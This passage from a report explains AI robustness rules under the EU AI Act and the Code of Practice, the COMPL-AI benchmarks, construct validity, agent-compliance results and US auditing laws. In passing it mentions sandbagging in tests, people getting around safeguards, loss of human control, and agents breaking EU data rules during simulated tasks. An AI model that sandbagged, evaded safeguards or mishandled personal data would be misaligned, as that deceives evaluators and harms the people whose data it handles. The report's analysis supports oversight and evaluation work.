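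The strongest remedy is to have someone who gains nothing from the case's success attack it. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes one form of this, a "countercase", which is a full assurance case for the opposite of the main claim. The recruitment company could pay an outside recruiter to argue that the program often changes its decisions for reasons unrelated to applicants' qualifications. It could also let that person choose the rewordings for the next 500 pairs, and report those results separately because the pairs would no longer be a random sample.

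## General-purpose models: robustness without a fixed purpose

The recruitment company could state an operating domain, a measure and a tolerance because it knew what its program was for. The developer of a large language model doesn't know this because the model is general-purpose. It can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many products. One customer may use it to rank CVs and another to summarise hospital notes, and the developer will never hear about most of these uses.

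The developer therefore can't list the inputs the model has to handle, and no single measure suits both a legal summary and a piece of software. A tolerance is just as hard to set. If typing errors change 1% of answers, that hardly matters for holiday suggestions but could be intolerable for drug doses.

Choosing the perturbations is harder still, because testers need to know which changes are harmless, and for a general-purpose model that depends on the use. A spelling mistake in a CV shouldn't affect how a recruitment program ranks the applicant, but a proofreading program has to react to the same mistake.

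Averaging over many tasks doesn't help much. In an invented example, typing errors change 0.2% of a model's answers in each of nine tasks and 18.2% in a tenth. The average is 2%, ten times the rate for each of the first nine tasks. It would badly mislead a customer whose product does the tenth task, where the rate is about nine times the average.

### What Article 55 requires

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Under Article 55, the provider of such a model must:

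- evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and carry out and document adversarial testing
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- keep track of serious incidents and report them
- ensure an "adequate" level of cybersecurity

Cybersecurity here includes protection against theft of the model and people getting around its safety measures. Nolte and colleagues ask whether "adequate" demands less than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. The two articles probably require the same standard, because the French, German, Spanish and Italian versions of the Act each use one word in both places, and all language versions of EU law have equal authority. English dictionaries do suggest that "adequate" is a lower standard, since something adequate only has to be good enough.

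Article 55 has no equivalent of Article 15's robustness duty. Nolte and colleagues point out that it covers attacks but not accidents, so a provider has no duty to make its model robust to noisy data or a changed population. Providers of models without systemic risk have no duty to ensure either robustness or cybersecurity. The Act doesn't explain the omission. Nolte and colleagues suspect it results from the political negotiations, because the Commission's first draft didn't deal with general-purpose models, and these models attracted a lot of media attention while the law was under discussion. They cite research suggesting that natural robustness matters for these models too.

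There is also a practical case for the omission, though legislators may not have considered it. Under Article 8, the required level of robustness depends on the system's purpose, and a general-purpose model has no fixed purpose. Once a company builds the model into a high-risk system, that system has a purpose and must meet Article 15.

The recruitment company is therefore responsible for a model it usually can't retrain. Article 53 entitles it to documentation that gives "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, but the model's developer doesn't have to reach any particular level of robustness. If the model ranks CVs differently when their layout changes, the recruitment company can add checks or switch to another model. For products that aren't high-risk, such as a chatbot that gives travel advice, neither the model's developer nor the company building the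 product has a robustness duty under these articles.

The criticism is therefore partly right. A pass mark for the model alone would make little sense, but legislators could have required developers to publish how much a model's results on each task change under ordinary perturbations. Customers could then have chosen a model based on how much variation they could tolerate.

### Evaluations and safeguards under the Code of Practice

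Providers can use the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet Article 55. Independent experts led the drafting, and the Commission published the final version in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. The code therefore offers providers less assurance than a harmonised standard, which gives them a presumption of conformity.

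The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, includes a statement by the experts who chaired the drafting. They assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to meet these duties. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations within a few years, and they wanted the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most advanced models.

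The chapter names four risks that every provider must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, loss of human control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. Under the Code, the provider sets its own measurable levels for each risk, defined mainly by what the model can do. It then explains which levels are acceptable and why, and adds a safety margin in case its tests have missed something.

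The rules on evaluation are more detailed. Evaluations must have internal validity (flaws in the test don't explain the result), external validity (the result also holds outside the test) and reproducibility (another team would get the same result). Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed these three qualities, along with portability, at a time when no standards existed for the quality of such evaluations. Under the Code, the provider also has to do the following:

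1. Try to bring out the model's full abilities, at least as well as the relevant attackers could. Testers must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model does worse in a test than it could.
2. Match the tools and software that people are likely to use with the model.
3. Give testers enough time, usually at least 20 working days, and appropriate access to a version with the fewest safeguards.
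4. Bring in qualified independent evaluators as well as its own staff.

A provider can skip the last step if it can't find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 working days. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

Under the Code, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The provider has to test whether they work as planned, whether anyone has got around them, and how likely they are to become less effective. Safeguards often fail against determined attackers, and Nolte and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee complete protection even against one known kind of attack. Compliance therefore depends largely on how "sufficiently" is interpreted, and the Code doesn't define it with a number.

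The chapter covers accidental failures only briefly. Its list of tendencies that could lead to systemic risk includes "lack of performance reliability", so a provider should consider unreliable performance if it might contribute to harm on a large scale. A model that misreads badly scanned CVs probably wouldn't meet that condition.

### COMPL-AI's route from principles to benchmarks

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, made the most complete early attempt to turn the AI Act into tests for language models. They worked in five steps:

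1. They started from six ethical principles in the Act's preamble, such as "technical robustness and safety".
2. They collected the Act's requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models, and grouped them under these principles.
3. They translated the legal requirements into technical ones, such as "robustness and predictability".
4. They chose existing benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring method, for each technical requirement.
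5. They converted every result to a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores being better, and averaged the scores.

They used five tests for robustness. One checks how much a model's performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changes when the questions contain spelling errors, use another dialect or are reworded. Two others make small edits that should change the answer, such as turning a positive film review into a negative one. These help because a model that ignored every edit would look perfectly stable in the exam test. The last two check for consistency, for example whether forecasts that should only rise over time do so.

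The legal basis is less convincing. Guldimann and colleagues apply this requirement to models with systemic risk because Article 55 requires adversarial testing. Nolte and colleagues read Article 55 as leaving out natural robustness, and their reading fits the wording better because a spelling error isn't an attack.

They tested 12 models, nine of them open and three closed. None is among the leading models today. These are some of the results:

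| Model | Robustness and safety | Privacy and data | Transparency | Fairness and diversity | Society and environment | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Yi-34B | 0.66 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Llama 2-70B | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

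Mistral-7B's score for robustness and safety is less than half of GPT-4 Turbo's, but its overall score is only 0.12 lower. Every model scored at least 0.96 on both privacy and society, and these two scores make up more than half of Mistral-7B's total. Guldimann and colleagues weighted the principles equally because the Act doesn't rank its requirements. But averaging lets a good score on toxic language offset a poor one on robustness, and the Act doesn't allow this.

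Some of the extreme scores are also uninformative. All 12 models got a perfect score for protecting personal data because the benchmark couldn't detect memorised data in any of them. They all got zero for traceability because none came with a built-in watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies text as machine-written. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

The researchers could not test models for other requirements. They found no adequate way to measure whether a model's explanations are sound, or its "corrigibility", which here means how easily people can correct or reverse its results. They couldn't check the training data because developers hadn't released it. They also couldn't assess human oversight, because it depends on the whole product and they tested only models.

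The researchers concluded that none of the models complied with the Act, mainly because developers had disclosed too little about training. The benchmark scores alone couldn't show whether a model complied, since no standard specifies whether 0.83 is a pass. The project is still useful because it shows which parts of the Act researchers could already test and which they could not.

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI* project page described a partial rebuild in March 2026. The suite now runs on Inspect, evaluation software from the UK AI Security Institute, and uses harder tests because some of the old ones had become too easy for newer models. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable. The team also planned to cover the Code's safety chapter but hadn't finished the update. The robustness tests had changed little apart from a harder version of the exam, and the list of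 benchmarks no longer had entries for privacy, copyright or watermarks.

### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A benchmark called "robustness" may measure something else. Construct validity is the degree to which a benchmark's score supports claims about the quality it is supposed to measure. If a model keeps its exam score when the questions contain spelling errors, that is good evidence that it can handle spelling errors in exam questions, but much weaker evidence that it will read a badly scanned medical record correctly.

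Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed how well language model benchmarks deal with this problem in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences and found 2,189 that mentioned both benchmarks and language models in the title or abstract. A language model narrowed these to 522, from which 29 experts chose and examined 445. The experts answered 21 questions about each paper, covering what its benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, scoring and claims.

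| What the papers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

Nearly half of the definitions were also contested, as with "harmlessness". 12.3% of the papers took all their questions from whatever datasets were easy to get. Bean and colleagues illustrate the danger of this with the example of AIME, a maths competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use convenient numbers, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle large, awkward ones.

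The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain, because agreement between two experts examining the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But this modest disagreement can't explain a figure as low as 16% for basic statistics. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences, which developers may use for their own safety evaluations.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, including clear definitions, representative samples, error analysis and checks for contamination, which happens when test questions or similar material end up in a model's training data. They also want tests to include reworded versions of the same question, which would add a small robustness test to every benchmark.

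Researchers can check construct validity by comparing scores across many models. As *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains, benchmarks for the same ability should agree with each other (convergent validity), and the pattern of correlations should separate them from benchmarks for other abilities (discriminant validity). The simplest mathematical version treats each score as

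*x* = *λθ* + *e*

where *θ* (theta) is the model's underlying ability, *λ* (lambda) is how strongly the benchmark reflects that ability, and *e* is everything else that affects the score. If the scores and the ability are on a standard scale and the errors are independent, two benchmarks for the same ability should have a correlation of *λ*₁ × *λ*₂. With both values at 0.8, that is 0.64.

Suppose two robustness benchmarks have a correlation of only 0.1, but one of them has a correlation of 0.9 with a general-knowledge exam. That benchmark probably measures general ability more than robustness. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts both of these comparisons to 56 AI benchmarks.

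In COMPL-AI, Guldimann and colleagues conclude that small models are not robust, because these models tended to score lower on the robustness tests. Larger models may be more robust, but the tests may also partly measure how much a model knows. Taori and colleagues had the same problem with image classifiers and solved it by comparing each model with others of similar accuracy. COMPL-AI's results cover twelve language models, which are too few to make this comparison well.

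Construct validity matters under the Code because a provider can skip independent evaluation of a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences. If those benchmarks measure a dangerous capability badly, the provider could skip the evaluation that would have found it. The provider must also know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk, but this condition is only useful if someone has checked for such differences.

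### Whether scores predict behaviour in use

A more direct test of a benchmark is whether models with better scores fail less often in use. The 2026 evidence on this is thin. A blog post by the technology vendor MolTrust (2026) reports on LARA, a leaderboard that the Aithos Foundation published in May. LARA tests models as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Thirteen leading models went through ten scenarios in more than 3,000 simulated runs, and evaluators checked whether the agents obeyed EU rules on AI and data protection. The best model complied 63% of the time and the worst 7%.

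These results suggest that a model can break the law while doing a task even if its developer has trained it to give acceptable answers. For example, INSAIT used COMPL-AI and found that DeepSeek's models rarely produce toxic text, but this is little evidence of how an agent would handle an employee's private data. LARA's scenarios are closer to real use than an exam is, but they are still simulations, and the figures come from a vendor's blog, which is a weak source.

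Neither COMPL-AI nor LARA compares a model's scores before release with its performance afterwards. A year-long study like the one suggested earlier for X-ray software could make this comparison for language models.

### How developers show compliance

In the EU, the Commission can demand information about general-purpose models, get access to the models themselves and order recalls. Providers have had to meet the rules for new models since August 2025, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers. Two days before that date, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that OpenAI had outlined how its safety work matches the Code. Such an account helps regulators find the relevant evidence, but it is the company's own description of its work.

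US states rely more on publication. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes the laws in California and New York, which both require large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they will assess and control serious risks. Illinois goes further and is the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

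The White House has a voluntary accord with AI companies. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that six of them have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

| Rules | What developers must do or have agreed to do | Outside check | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Evaluate models, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | The Commission can examine models and order recalls | Enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
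| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and report critical incidents within 15 days | No annual independent audit | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish a framework and report critical incidents within 72 hours | No annual independent audit | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Submit to an audit | Annual independent audit | Audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Form internal safety teams and hire auditors | Outside auditors | 31 December 2026 |

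Publication lets researchers and journalists compare companies' promises, but they can't see most of the evidence behind them. An auditor can see more if the company or the law allows it. The accord's minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the first auditors may have little except a company's own rules to judge it against.

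### Auditing a developer against its own framework

The Code distinguishes "adherence", whether a company does what its framework requires, from "adequacy", whether the framework is good enough for the risks. A provider must assess both at least once a year after releasing a model. An audit could do this, but the provider can also do it itself. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists risk assurance among four responsibilities that each provider must assign, alongside risk oversight, risk ownership, and support and monitoring.

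There is a good argument that an audit of adherence tests only whether a company keeps its promises. Suppose two companies test their safeguards with the same 1,000 attacks. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Promised share blocked | Attacks blocked | Attacks that succeed | Audit result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90% | 920 | 80 | Pass |
| Company B | 99% | 980 | 20 | Fail |

Company B's safeguards let through a quarter as many attacks, but it fails the audit because it promised more. Next year, its lawyers will probably recommend promising only 95%. An auditor who only checks whether a company kept its own commitments will miss commitments that are too weak.

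The counterargument is that a promise can itself be about robustness. If a company commits in its framework to blocking 99% of a stated set of attacks, an auditor who repeats the test measures the safeguards directly. The company can't lower the pass mark after seeing the results, and customers and regulators can see from the published framework that Company A promised less. The Code also requires the framework to be state of the art, so the Commission can object to one that falls well short of what other companies do.

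Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on what the auditor is allowed to do. An auditor who only reads policies and interviews staff can establish consistency but not robustness. To test robustness, the auditor needs access to the model, time to choose and run new attacks, and permission to report that a threshold is too low even if the company met it. A law that requires an "independent audit" without these powers could lead to many favourable reports about weak promises.

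Even a thorough audit of this kind might not cover ordinary accidents, because a framework written for the Code deals with weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The recruitment company would still have to test how its supplier's model handles a badly scanned CV, and repeat the test whenever the supplier updates the model.
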